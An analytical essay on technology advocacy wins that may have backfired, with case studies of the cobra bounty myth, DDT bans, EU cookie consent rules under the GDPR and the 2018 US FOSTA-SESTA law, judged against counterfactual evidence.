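# Technology advocacy victories that backfired, and how AI safety campaigners could anticipate them

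## What counts as a campaign victory that backfired

Road-safety campaigners in many countries have won laws that make drivers wear seatbelts. A belted driver is less likely to die in a crash, but may drive less carefully and cause more crashes.

An *advocacy victory* is a law, treaty or binding policy that a campaign sought and obtained, wholly or in large part. Some of its results follow directly from the rule, as when a seat belt holds a driver in the seat. A *second-order effect* comes from how firms, users or governments respond to the rule, as when a driver takes a bend faster because of the belt. Critics of a reform often call any such effect a backfire, but that use is too broad, because second-order effects may be good or bad and many are trivial.

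A victory *backfires* when it leaves the campaign's own goal worse off than it would have been without the victory. A *side effect* is harm to some other goal, whether or not it outweighs what the victory achieved. A *plain failure* leaves the campaign's goal about where it would have been anyway. Each definition compares what happened with a *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe. After a seatbelt law, road deaths may rise because traffic doubled, or fall even though the law did harm, because they were already falling and would have fallen faster without it.

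One law can fit all of these descriptions. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a seatbelt law saves a hundred people in cars each year but leads people to drive faster, which kills a hundred more pedestrians. The law succeeded for a motorists' association that wanted to protect its members. It failed for a campaign to reduce total road deaths, because the total stayed the same. It had a side effect on cyclists, who took no part in the campaign and now find the roads more frightening. It backfired for a residents' group that supported it to make its streets safer to walk on. Anyone who claims that a law backfired therefore has to name the goal, and campaigns are usually coalitions with several goals.

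### Why plans go wrong

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He named five causes.

- **Ignorance.** People act without knowing enough, often for the sound reason that finding out would take time they do not have.
- **Error.** They misread the situation, or they choose a method because it worked before and do not check that conditions are still the same.
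- **Immediate interest.** Someone who badly wants the first result of an action stops looking at the later ones.
- **Basic values.** People do a thing because they think it right, whatever follows. Merton's example was the Protestant ascetic, whose hard work and thrift piled up the wealth that eventually wore asceticism away.
- **Self-defeating prediction.** A public forecast changes the behaviour it describes. Marx predicted growing misery for workers, his writing helped to spread labour organisation, and the unions slowed the process he had foretold.

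Immediate interest and basic values hold a campaign together, so campaigners are probably more likely than most people to be misled by them. A group that has spent ten years on one bill has little desire to read a memo on what happens after it passes. Self-defeating predictions make it harder to judge critics later, because if legislators heed a warning and amend the bill, the harm never happens and the critic looks foolish.

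Merton distinguished unanticipated results from bad ones. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, also distinguishes unintended results from unexpected ones. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness does not intend the drowsiness but expects it, and tells the patient not to drive. Campaigners too sometimes foresee a harm and accept it, which calls for a different remedy than a harm that takes them by surprise.

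### Hirschman's warning

The claim that a reform has backfired is one of the oldest arguments in politics. The economist Albert Hirschman traced it through two centuries of opposition to the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state. In 1833 the English writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton argued that poor relief created the distress it was meant to cure, and in 1984 Charles Murray made the same argument about American welfare. In his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which he developed into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Hirschman concluded both that opponents of reform constantly allege perverse effects and that such effects are much rarer than the allegations.

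The book sorts the standard objections into three types. "Perversity" means that a reform worsens what it was meant to improve, "futility" means that it changes nothing fundamental, and "jeopardy" means that it endangers an earlier achievement. These correspond closely to backfire, plain failure and one kind of side effect.

Hirschman doubted most perversity claims because second-order effects usually reduce a benefit without eliminating it, so that "some positive margin survives". He thought, for example, that careless driving by people wearing seatbelts might cause some extra accidents but was quite unlikely to raise total deaths. Even Sam Peltzman, the economist whose name is attached to the effect, did not find that it did. His 1975 result was one of futility, not perversity, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) notes in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*. Hirschman also investigated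 Law 200, a land reform that Colombia passed in 1936. By most local accounts, from conservatives and radicals alike, it had caused landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to turn into owners. After going through the historical record, he concluded that both groups had defamed the law, which had produced a variety of useful results.

Hirschman argues from examples and never counted how often reforms of any kind turn out perverse. His argument also relies on the idea that policy-making is repetitive and incremental, so that policymakers can use past mistakes to correct today's rule. Policymakers writing the first law on a new technology have no such history to draw on.

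Hirschman's own lecture contains a good candidate for a real backfire. Critics of English poor relief, who had warned about its perverse effects, won the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, which confined aid to workhouses and made them grim enough to deter applicants. Demonstrations and riots followed, and much of the north never fully applied the law. Hirschman thought the experience discredited their case against poor relief for a long time and may have made it easier to establish the British welfare state.

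So the accusation's popularity does not show that any particular instance of it is false. Sunstein, who largely agrees with Hirschman, concedes that a few "nudges", policies that steer people but leave them free to choose, do aggravate the problem they address. He cites an argument by Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes that automatic enrolment in American pension plans may reduce total saving. More people join, but a default contribution of 3 percent can lead them to save less than they would have chosen for themselves. Sunstein also counted the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein among the users of reactionary rhetoric, because they had argued that nudges draw support away from deeper reform. In *The rhetoric of reaction extended* (2023), they called this a striking rhetorical move too, and they have a point, because labelling a claim as reactionary does not show whether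 it is true.

Sunstein's answer is to run experiments, which works for a pension form but much less well for a treaty. The burden of proof still applies to laws, though, and a plausible story does not meet it. In an essay for The American Prospect, written after the book, Hirschman described a memorandum on a plan to withhold child support from absent fathers' wages. It listed many conceivable bad reactions, including fathers taking work off the books, pressing for abortions, or moving to another state under a new name. All of these could happen, but he wrote that merely picturing them gives very little indication of how often they will.

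### Four questions

A claim of backfire is worth believing to the extent that it survives four questions.

1. **What did the campaign win?** The answer lies in the text of the rule, with its exemptions and dates, and not in what people later called it.
2. **What changed, compared with the counterfactual?** A before-and-after figure is only a start. Somebody has to estimate where the trend was going, or find a similar place without the rule.
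3. **Did the rule cause the change?** Other things happen in the same years, and a harm that began before the rule needs another explanation.
4. **Who gave warning beforehand?** A useful warning has a date and describes the mechanism. A general prophecy of disaster from people who oppose every such law is worth much less.

### The cobras and the mosquitoes

The most famous backfire story fails these questions. In the usual telling, British officials in colonial Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after the story in a 2001 book. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) and Le Breton's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024) both found little historical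 evidence for the story.

Snake bounties did exist, but the well-documented ones were elsewhere. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, an archival study by an Indian snake-rescue group, traces the rumour to Madras. In 1872 the government there offered two annas, an eighth of a rupee, for each venomous snake. Hunters brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873, and the year's bill came to £15,728. In May 1873 the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A London newspaper reported the change along with an allegation that people were breeding cobras for the money. The newspaper doubted the allegation because the scrubland seemed to have an endless supply of snakes to catch. By 1877 the Government of Bombay was using the rumour as a reason not to raise its own rewards, though it cited no breeder.

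Ten years later that government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether the rumours were true. The society's secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied that they were "highly improbable" and that, to the best of his knowledge, no cobra had ever bred in confinement (*Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward*, 1887, in the society's journal). He suspected the rumours came from people who collected snakes' eggs and hatched them to see whether the young would earn a reward. The rumour was still circulating in 1907, when a member of the British Parliament asked the government to stop the rewards, saying that snake charmers bred snakes for them (Hansard). The minister replied that the whole of India usually spent no more than £200 a year on the rewards.

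This evidence doesn't rule out that someone bred snakes for money. Phipson was giving an opinion, and the journal added that someone should establish the truth. But the Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, and without breeders, nobody would have released cobras and made the problem worse.

The story about DDT is harder to judge because parts of it are true. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) argued that overuse of pesticides, especially DDT, was harming wildlife and people. Her accusers say the resulting ban brought malaria back just as spraying was about to defeat it. The Ayn Rand Institute's *Reject Environmentalism, Not DDT* cites Sri Lanka, where cases fell from 2.8 million in 1948 to 17 in 1963. Conservative websites often blame the ban for tens of millions of deaths, a figure that Palmer (2016) calls untenable.

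The campaign won less than a full ban on DDT. The United States ended farm use in 1972 but kept an exception for public-health emergencies. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on long-lived pollutants, restricts DDT worldwide but lets governments use it against disease where they have no safe, effective and affordable alternative, as the BRS Secretariat's *Collective Action against DDT* explains.

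The timing is wrong as well. According to John Quiggin and Tim Lambert, writing in Prospect in 2008, Sri Lanka had 29 cases in 1964, declared victory and stopped spraying. By 1968–69 it had half a million cases. It went back to DDT, but farmers had used so much of it that the mosquitoes had become resistant, and in the mid-1970s the country changed to another insecticide. The epidemic came before the American ban, and Carson had warned of resistance in her book. Quiggin and Lambert write as her defenders, and the magazine published a reply from Roger Bate, one of the campaigners they attack, but their dates still undercut the claim that the ban caused the epidemic. They also describe a "malaria clock" run by the activist Steve Milloy, which attributed every malaria death since 1972 to the ban, implying that malaria would otherwise have vanished that year.

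The true part is that DDT's reputation discouraged its use in some places. Allan Schapira, a World Health Organization official, said donors had sometimes insisted on another insecticide even where DDT was the best choice. The strongest case is South Africa, where the provinces of KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga stopped spraying houses with DDT in 1996 because residents disliked it, according to *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010*. They switched to pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticide that seemed equally good. A mosquito species that earlier spraying had eliminated then came back, resistant to pyrethroids. In 2000 KwaZulu-Natal reported more than 40,000 malaria cases and over 300 deaths, according to *High levels of imported asymptomatic malaria but limited local transmission in KwaZulu-Natal*.

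Even here the insecticide was only part of the cause. The malaria parasite was becoming resistant to the standard drug in the same years, and Barnes and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden*, list both drug and insecticide resistance as main contributors. The recovery doesn't show how much each mattered, because the province brought back DDT in March 2000 and also introduced a new drug combination. Cases fell by more than 99 percent in three years, and Duffy and Mutabingwa (2005), in *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa*, credit both measures. Giving up DDT probably did lead to deaths in KwaZulu-Natal, but no treaty required it. The harm was a side effect of DDT's bad reputation in two provinces, and the deaths were far fewer than tens of millions.

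### Cases chosen for their failure

Stories like these circulate because people collect examples of failure. Hirschman complained that policies with few unintended consequences go unnoticed, and that welcome surprises do too, since nobody has to fix them. He observed that critics of welfare talk about the incentive not to work but never mention that people are unlikely to blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit.

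The same bias affects any set of cases chosen because they went wrong. If technology campaigns had won 200 laws, five examples of backfires would be consistent with a backfire rate of 5 percent (ten laws) or 50 percent (a hundred laws). The examples would also be a poor guide to causes. If legislators had passed all five laws in a hurry, haste would seem to be the cause, but testing that would require checking how many good laws were passed just as fast.

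Critics had called European cookie rules, the American law on online sex trafficking, Germany's nuclear exit, biofuel mandates and Europe's rules on genetically modified crops failures long before anyone compared them, so these cases can't show how often victories backfire. Ozone protection and airbags, where regulators found and corrected the side effects, provide some contrast, but adding two hand-picked successes does not make the set a representative sample. The set also leaves out predictions of harm that never came true, because people forget them. To estimate how often victories backfire, a researcher would have to start with every law that campaigns won in a given field and period, whatever its outcome.

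## Cookie consent and the GDPR

Since 2009, European law has required websites to get visitors' consent before storing most cookies on their devices. Cookies are small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. An online shop needs one to remember what is in a customer's basket. But an advertising company whose code runs on thousands of sites can also use cookies to follow a person from one site to the next, and privacy advocates wanted people to be able to refuse this tracking.

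They won that right in two stages. In 2009 the EU amended the ePrivacy Directive, its 2002 law on privacy in electronic communications, to make consent a condition for placing cookies. In April 2016 it passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from 25 May 2018. The GDPR covers all personal data, including cookie identifiers. Consent has to be opt-in, and the request has to name the purposes and every third party that will process the data. Firms must also process no more personal data than they need, a principle called data minimisation. Earlier privacy laws had capped fines at between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country, as Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues explain in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022). The GDPR raised the cap to €20 million or 4 percent of a firm's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

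### How a consent rule became a banner

Neither law requires a banner, and a site that stores only the cookies it needs to work doesn't have to ask for consent. But many sites depend on advertising, and *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites research finding that ad prices fall by half without cookie identifiers. The GDPR allows other legal grounds for using data, but regulators discouraged websites from relying on the obvious one, a firm's "legitimate interest". So almost every site that wanted the advertising money had to ask each visitor for consent, and the sites designed these requests themselves, with an incentive to get visitors to agree.

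Suppliers called consent management platforms sold ready-made consent pop-ups. In 2018 most sites that asked for consent offered a button marked "OK" and another marked "More Options", and visitors had to click the second to find a way to refuse. Many sites loaded third-party cookies before the visitor clicked anything. The Irish and Dutch regulators pointed out that this broke the GDPR, but the practice was still widespread in 2019. Other sites showed only formal compliance, meeting the letter of the rule while carrying on much as before.

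Firms had little reason to fear enforcement. National authorities enforce the GDPR, and 21 of 30 told the EU's central privacy regulator that they lacked the staff, money or technical means to enforce it properly. According to Johnson and colleagues, the first GDPR fines for cookie practices on websites came in December 2020, two and a half years after the law began to apply, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. The French regulator fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million in January 2022.

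### What people click

*Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) tracks clicks on the cookie banners of one supplier, illow. Until August 2022, illow's European banner had two buttons and no way to refuse everything in one click. The company then added a "Reject All" button, and visitors chose it about 20 percent of the time. In December it added an "X" in the corner that closed the banner and counted as a refusal, and refusals rose above 70 percent.

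Europeans wanted the banner gone and chose the quickest way to dismiss it. Their choices changed that winter because illow had changed what the quickest option did, presumably not because they had changed their minds about tracking. The comparison is imperfect because illow moved the banner to the top of the page and blurred everything behind it at the same time, which probably led people who used to ignore the banner to click something.

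*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) tested eight consent notice designs in an experiment, showing each participant several of them in a balanced order. The designs varied in whether the first page had a reject button, whether the notice blocked the page, and how finely people could choose between purposes or companies. The paper found that design influenced people's answers. A "dark pattern" is an interface that steers people towards a choice that suits its owner, and a site can still use one after adding a reject button. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86 percent of the sites that offered a reject option still used visual tricks to favour acceptance.

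However, acceptance rates are an imperfect measure of manipulation. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) points out that people who click "accept" out of habit will do so whatever colour the button is, so an experiment can miss an obvious trick. Surveys do not help much either. In one cited by *Senseful Consense*, 33 percent of people said they customise their cookie choices, which is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of illow's visitors, who mostly clicked whatever closed the banner fastest.

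The Austrian privacy group noyb says that 3 to 10 percent of people want online tracking, depending on the study, yet banners achieve consent rates of up to 90 percent. Noyb is a campaign group and probably chose the most extreme figures. But even if the gap were much smaller, a click on "accept" would be poor evidence of the free and informed choice the law was meant to secure.

### What happened to the trackers

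A commercial web page typically loads code from advertising networks, analytics services, video hosts and social-media companies. Johnson and colleagues counted these firms, which they call vendors, on more than 27,000 popular sites. Their software opened each home page as if from France, once just before 25 May 2018 and thirteen more times up to December, and recorded every outside domain the browser contacted.

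Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three-quarters of that fall came within a couple of days, so the GDPR seems the only plausible cause. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google.

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. The index for the vendor market rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171. Excluding Google and Facebook, it fell slightly.

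Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where sites still used about 6 percent fewer vendors than before and concentration was still about 6 percent higher. Johnson and colleagues interpret the rebound cautiously because the GDPR affected nearly every site they might have used for comparison. Vendor use had been growing by about 6 percent a year, so without the law the average might have reached 15 vendors per site by December, slightly more than it did. A plausible reason for the rebound is lack of enforcement, with sites cutting back when they feared fines, but no fines coming and the industry settling its own norms.

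Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 sites from May 2017 to November 2018, covering the trend before and after the law took effect. On European sites with European visitors, contacts with outside domains immediately fell by 7.6 percent, then began growing again. Contacts with domains that set cookies fell by 10.4 percent and did not return to their earlier growth. This is the best evidence that the GDPR reduced tracking for longer than a few weeks. Browser changes may explain part of the decline, since these contacts dropped again in October 2018, around the time that new versions of Safari and Firefox began to block cross-site cookies. The data end six months after the law took effect, so they don't show whether the reduction lasted longer.

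They found a much smaller rise in concentration, of 1.68 percent, partly because they measured it differently. They viewed sites as an American visitor would and combined all the domains each company owns, which gave Google an initial share of almost 30 percent. Google lost sites, as other vendors did, but it lost relatively fewer, so its share rose by 0.27 percentage points. Because the index squares each share, that small gain is enough to account for almost the whole increase in concentration.

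### A warning from 2011

*Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) had predicted that consent rules would favour large firms with many services. The paper circulated in September 2011, two years after the ePrivacy amendment and more than four years before the EU passed the GDPR.

The model has two websites. A generalist, such as Google News, covers all of a reader's interests with quality *q*<sub>L</sub>. A specialist, such as a celebrity gossip site, covers only a share *s* of those interests, but with higher quality *q*<sub>H</sub>. A reader who adds the specialist to the generalist therefore gains *s*(*q*<sub>H</sub> − *q*<sub>L</sub>). Each site earns, per reader, the share of the reader's interests it serves multiplied by *p*<sub>T</sub> if it uses personal data to target its ads, or by a smaller amount, *p*<sub>U</sub>, if it doesn't. The specialist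 must spend a fixed sum *F* to open.

A consent rule adds one thing. Readers now bear a cost *d*, in time and bother, for each firm that asks to use their data. Without the rule the specialist opens whenever *s* × *p*<sub>T</sub> is more than *F*. With the rule, readers will consent only if what the specialist adds is worth more to them than *d*. If it isn't, the specialist has to make do with untargeted ads. The rule keeps out every specialist for which

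*s*(*q*<sub>H</sub> − *q*<sub>L</sub>) < *d*  and  *s* × *p*<sub>U</sub> < *F* < *s* × *p*<sub>T</sub>.

In an invented example, the specialist covers a fifth of the reader's interests (*s* = 0.2), with quality 12 against the generalist's 10. Each consent reduces the reader's benefit by 1. Targeted ads bring in 100, untargeted ads 50, and opening the site costs 15. Adding the specialist is worth 0.2 × (12 − 10) = 0.4 to the reader, which is less than the 1 lost by consenting.

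| The specialist's options | Do readers use it? | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent rule, targeted ads | Yes | 20 | 5 |
| Consent rule, asks for consent | No | 0 | −15 |
| Consent rule, untargeted ads | Yes | 10 | −5 |

With the rule in force, the specialist never opens. The generalist has to ask for consent too, but a reader who refused would lose the other four-fifths of their reading, worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, to avoid the same cost of 1. So readers agree, and the generalist earns 100 instead of the 80 it would have earned with a competitor. The rule therefore gives the incumbent an advantage even though it applies equally to both firms.

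The result depends on readers facing the same nuisance once per firm, however much or little the firm does for them. If the nuisance were proportional to the share of interests served, it would be 0.2 for the specialist's request, and the reader would accept it for a gain of 0.4. Price also matters, because a shop could offer a discount to make up for the nuisance, but a free website has no price to cut. Campbell and colleagues therefore expected the worst effects on the advertising-funded internet.

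The warning was a good one because it gave a date and a mechanism, and was precise enough to turn into a forecast and score. It got the direction right. Google gained share, and Peukert and colleagues found that less popular websites did most of the cutting back. The mechanism is more doubtful. If visitors had been refusing small firms, concentration should have risen most on sites that asked for consent, but Johnson and colleagues found that the concentration index rose by 25 points both on sites with consent pop-ups and on sites without them. Apparently the websites were choosing the large vendors, perhaps because those vendors offered a better product or looked legally safer. Neither study could test the model's central claim, because neither could count the specialist sites that never opened.

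Campbell and colleagues also suggested that regulators could remedy the problem by standardising consent requests, so that each takes less effort, or by letting people consent once for all firms. They doubted that a single consent would work while the law let people make exceptions for particular firms.

### The attempt to get rid of the banners

Browsers can already send a user's preferences to a website. More than 15 years ago, some browsers introduced "Do Not Track", a setting for telling sites that the user did not want to be tracked. The advertising industry ignored it. In the late 2010s, the European Parliament tried to make a similar signal binding but failed in the face of strong resistance from industry, as Dachwitz recounts in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026), an article for the German news site Netzpolitik.

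In November 2025 the European Commission tried again, putting the signal into the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data law. Under Article 88b of the amended GDPR, people could have recorded their choices in a browser, an operating system or a separate program, and websites would have had to respect them. The choice would still have been made site by site, but with almost no effort, which in the 2011 model means a *d* close to zero. Sites would also have had to wait at least six months before asking again. The Commission exempted news media to protect their advertising income. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, thought this undermined the aim of a consistent system.

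Privacy groups disliked most of the Omnibus but welcomed this part. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) called it one of the few measures that would simplify anything for consumers. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, accepted the aim but wanted the rules to stay in ePrivacy law, with tighter safeguards.

Google asked for the article to be deleted, calling the signal a "proven-failed architecture" in a submission that Heer quotes in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (2026). Business chambers made the same request in a joint paper published by the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026). They supported the goal of ending "cookie fatigue" but considered a browser-level signal technically outdated and legally inconsistent. Other critics feared that European firms would have to spend more on advertising and that the system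 would create new gatekeepers, according to Euronews (2026). The gatekeeper worry deserves some weight because browser makers would design the settings page, although Google opposed the article despite making Chrome.

On 18 June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, produced a draft without Article 88b. Germany, France and Poland had asked for its removal. noyb blames a Google lobbying paper, whose claims about lost advertising it calls wildly exaggerated. The governments themselves cited possible harm to the European economy. Lobbyists asked for the removal beforehand, but that doesn't show that they changed any government's mind, and noyb writes only that pressure was "presumably" the reason.

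The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the position keeps cookie consent in the ePrivacy Directive and deletes Article 88b. Sites would not need consent for six listed purposes, including counting their audience and measuring ads based only on the page a person is reading. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Germany thought three months was long enough. It had also wanted the Commission to study the effects of the change beforehand, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

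None of this is law, and Article 88b could still be restored. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and talks with the Council can begin only after that. Parliament's two lead negotiators have more than 1,500 amendments to work through and disagree about the whole package. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as refusing any compromise on data protection and the conservative Aura Salla as wanting "a real deregulation agenda".

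The privacy movement is campaigning to abolish the cookie banner, while parts of the advertising industry are defending the system that produces it. This is lock-in, in which groups that profit from a flawed rule keep it in place. Firms have spent eight years learning how to get users to consent through pop-ups, and an automatic signal would make most of that skill useless.

### Who is to blame for the banners

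Privacy groups blame the industry for cookie banners. In noyb's *Open Letter* of September 2026, nineteen organisations, businesses and academics describe the banners as "malicious compliance" and point out that no EU law requires them. On this view, the law forbade tracking without permission, firms responded with confusing banners, and regulators failed to stop them.

The evidence on design and on late fines supports much of that. But the banner was not purely the advertisers' idea. In May 2011 the British privacy regulator advised that browser settings might be enough for some cookies while others might need pop-up windows, as Campbell and colleagues noted at the time. Organisations other than advertisers also use banners. There is one on the web page where the Council of the EU published *Digital rulebook* (2026), its announcement of the October position. That banner is about as honest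 as one can be, with a plain button for refusing, but it still interrupts readers to ask permission to compile anonymous statistics about visitors.

Earlier enforcement would therefore have produced fairer banners, but probably not fewer of them. Illow's figures suggest that if closing the box counted as a no, most people would refuse, and sites would have to find other income or drop the trackers. That would have served the campaign well, but it also gave firms a strong reason to prevent it. A rule invites this response when it lets the party that profits from one answer word the question, and a drafter could have foreseen this in 2009 without any data.

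### Which goals the rules served

The campaign partly achieved its goal of reducing tracking. The number of third-party cookies on European sites fell and stayed lower throughout the period Peukert and colleagues studied, when it would otherwise have increased. The 2018 data therefore do not support the claim that consent rules backfired on privacy.

The consent requirement was also meant to let people decide for themselves, and at this it has mostly failed. Visitors can now refuse, which is worth something to those who take the trouble, but most people's answers depend largely on how the consent box is designed.

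Web users and small advertising firms bore the side effects. noyb estimates that Europeans spend hundreds of millions of hours a year on cookie banners. Small advertising firms lost ground to Google, though the loss was modest in 2018 and these studies did not track it after that.

The consent rule could still backfire politically. noyb concedes that banners have become the symbol of excessive EU regulation, and the Commission promoted the Omnibus partly by promising fewer of them. The Omnibus would also make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data, and civil-society groups called it the greatest setback ever for digital rights in the EU. If irritation with banners helps it pass, the consent rule will have helped undo some of the protection its supporters won in 2016. But the Commission had other motives, chiefly cutting costs for business, and might well have proposed the same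 changes if cookie banners had never existed.

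## The 2018 US law on online sex trafficking (FOSTA-SESTA)

The 2018 US law exposed websites to lawsuits and prosecution over sex trafficking. Some websites responded by closing whole sections where trafficking might happen, whereas European websites could respond to the consent rules by adding a banner. Sex workers had used such sections to find clients and check whether those clients were dangerous.

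Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. This blocks most lawsuits and state prosecutions over those posts, but it has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions.

### The campaign against Backpage

Anti-trafficking groups wanted to change Section 230 mainly because of Backpage, a classified-advertising site that owed its size partly to an earlier campaign. In 2010 Craigslist, then the leading site for commercial sex, closed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and buyers and sellers moved to Backpage, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

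A Senate subcommittee later obtained a million pages of Backpage's documents. Senator Rob Portman, who led the inquiry, said they showed the company deleting words such as "schoolgirl" from ads for underage girls and then running the ads. Kubiiki Pride found her missing 14-year-old daughter for sale on the site, and Backpage refused to take the ad down because Pride had not paid for it. When the family sued, a court ruled that Section 230 protected the company. Senators retold Pride's story on the day of their final vote (*Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017*, Congressional Record, 2018).

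Shared Hope International, Covenant House, the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women and dozens of other groups, along with survivors and their families, asked Congress to let victims sue such sites and let state prosecutors charge them. In December 2017 a House committee offered a different bill, which created a new federal crime but left out the changes to Section 230 that the groups wanted, and they opposed it. Two months later the House combined that bill, known as FOSTA, with provisions from the Senate's Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA).

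- It let victims sue a website in federal court if the site's own conduct breaks the federal law against sex trafficking.
- It let state prosecutors charge a website for conduct that would break that law or fall under the new federal crime.
- It made it a crime to run a website "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The maximum sentence is 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or if the operator recklessly disregards its contribution to trafficking.

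The law therefore gave the campaign what it had asked for, but it also included a crime from the bill the campaign had opposed. That crime covers prostitution, including by adults who sell sex by choice, which is illegal in nearly all of the United States. Federal law defines sex trafficking more narrowly, as commercial sex involving a child, or an adult under force, fraud or coercion.

### How websites responded

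Craigslist closed its personal ads, including those from people looking for a date or a friend, within days of the Senate vote on 21 March 2018. Other websites also closed sections, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren. In June, plaintiffs led by the Woodhull Freedom Foundation (2018), which campaigns for sexual freedom, challenged the law in court. One plaintiff complained that the platforms he used had shut down because their operators feared liability.

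Craigslist would have had a good defence, since the new crime requires intent. But a company deciding whether to keep a section open has to weigh what the section earns against the cost of defending itself in many states and a small chance of a long prison sentence. It also could not easily remove only the criminal ads. Justice Department officials told GAO that ads rarely, if ever, indicate that the person advertised is a trafficking victim. A cautious site therefore had reason to remove everything that looked like commercial sex, and a very cautious site had reason to remove anything that might lead to it.

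Sex workers lost more than a place to advertise. Before the vote, a sex-worker organiser told Reason (2018) that the bill would undo client screening, references from other workers and "bad date" lists, which warn of dangerous clients. Sex workers who find clients online can check a name and agree terms before meeting, whereas those working on the street have to judge a stranger in seconds.

### The law and the seizure of Backpage

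Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, and President Trump signed FOSTA-SESTA five days later. Many sites then moved their servers and web addresses abroad, mostly to Europe, and buyers and sellers scattered among them. This is *displacement*, the movement of a restricted activity to a place, firm or form that the rule does not reach. GAO concluded that the seizure and the law came too close together to attribute the changes to either one.

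The effects of the law and the Backpage seizure are hard to separate across the whole market, but some are easier to attribute. Craigslist closed its personals section two weeks before the seizure, so the bill is a much more likely cause. The seizure did not depend on the new law, because prosecutors used older laws on racketeering and money laundering to charge seven people who had owned or run Backpage.

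The most damaging finding in the GAO report is that the FBI became much less able to find trafficking victims and their traffickers after Backpage closed, according to a 2019 bureau document. Backpage had defied the Senate's subpoenas, but it generally answered legal requests from investigators, who also knew the site well. Foreign sites may ignore such requests, and getting evidence through a foreign government can take months or years. The FBI linked the decline to Backpage's takedown, though critics often cite it as a result of FOSTA-SESTA.

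The law may still have made it harder for the trade to recover. When Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010, the trade moved to another American company. In 2018 no dominant successor emerged, and anyone thinking of starting one in the United States faced a new crime with a maximum sentence of 25 years. But the government had also just charged Backpage's owners, which might have been enough of a deterrent by itself.

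Sellers also moved to social media, dating apps and messaging services, where encryption, false names and disappearing messages hinder the police. According to GAO's data, traffickers' use of these services had been rising since 2014, well before either event.

### How often prosecutors used it

GAO found at least 11 federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who controlled sites for commercial sex. Most relied on older racketeering and money-laundering laws. By March 2021, prosecutors had charged the aggravated form of the new crime, which carries up to 25 years in prison, in only one case, against the owner of CityXGuide in June 2020. They had charged the basic form in one other case, in 2019, and the judge acquitted the defendant on that count.

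Victims had gained little from the new offence either. No court had ordered compensation under it. One person had sued under it for $26 million, and the court had dismissed the case.

Justice Department officials told GAO that the numbers were low because the law was new and could not apply to earlier conduct, and because the older charges were working. They still saw some use for the law, because it allows longer sentences and gives a jury another charge to convict on. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO director responsible for the report, told Filter, in *Federal Watchdog*, that it "may be premature" to call the law of little use after three years. Her caution about its future use is reasonable, but supporters had presented the change as urgent, and federal prosecutors were already winning cases against such sites without it.

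### Evidence on violence

The Brookings article *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* says studies suggest that the law probably put sex workers at greater risk by pushing some of them onto the street. The mechanism is plausible, but the figures that opponents circulated in 2018 predate the law, so they can't measure its effect.

One set of figures came from the Sacramento branch of the Sex Workers Outreach Project, which interviewed local sex workers for a 2015 report. In testimony that Survivors Against SESTA collected in *Letters in Opposition*, the branch said that 18 percent had moved to the street after earlier crackdowns on internet advertising and that 59 percent had been raped at least once. An advocacy group chose and interviewed the participants, all in one region, so they may not resemble sex workers elsewhere. The 59 percent figure also doesn't show whether the rapes happened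 on the street or through online work, the comparison that matters here.

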